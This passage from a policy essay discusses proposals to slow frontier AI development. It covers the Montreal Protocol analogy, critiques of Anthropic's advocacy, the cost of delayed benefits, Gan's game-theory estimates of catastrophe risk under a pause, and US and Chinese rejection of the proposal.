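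Two of the Montreal Protocol's advantages would be hard to reproduce in an agreement to slow frontier AI. Companies could replace the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, but nothing else offers what frontier AI might offer to an army or an economy. Scientists can also detect violations of the protocol in the air, whereas a secret training run leaves no trace that spreads around the world. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell.

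### Who would gain from a slowdown

Anthropic would benefit from some kinds of slowdown, which makes Amodei an awkward advocate for one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Other critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading firms and their profits.

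Whether a slowdown would protect the leading companies from competition depends on the rule. Expensive audits for every developer would keep small competitors out. A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would help competitors, because followers could keep advancing while the leaders waited, as they do in Gan's model. An agreement among the leading companies deserves the most suspicion, since they could use safety as an excuse to delay products and keep prices high, which is a good reason to have public officials set the limits.

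Another criticism is that Anthropic helped to create the race it now wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) responds that this is a poor trade-off if even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

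Slowing down also delays the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented. Gan's simulation suggests that the first years of a joint pause would reduce the risk the most. Under the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent with no pause, 27 percent after one year, 7 percent after two, 2.3 percent after three and 1.5 percent after four. Someone who accepted these estimates could still think the fourth year lowers the risk too little to justify the delay, and someone who thought the initial risk was 2 percent might reject even the first year.

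Politicians most often object that a slowdown could not bind China. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong argument against stopping alone for long, since in Gan's model the leader can safely pause for only 12 months. The objection is weaker against a verified agreement, because China would have to stop too, and the United States could restart if it found that China hadn't.

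Neither the US nor the Chinese government has accepted the proposed slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected it in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese state media dismissed Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. The two governments have held talks since then, but neither has publicly offered to limit how fast its developers advance.

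China's complaint points to a practical problem with pairing a slowdown with a permanent American lead. In Gan's main example, each country expects half of the strategic control that AI will bring, whether they cooperate or race. If the leader expects 60 percent, the follower has less to gain from the agreement and more reason to risk cheating. With the same inspectors at the same price, the agreement lasts less than three months instead of almost 19. If the follower expects slightly more than half, the agreement lasts more than two years.
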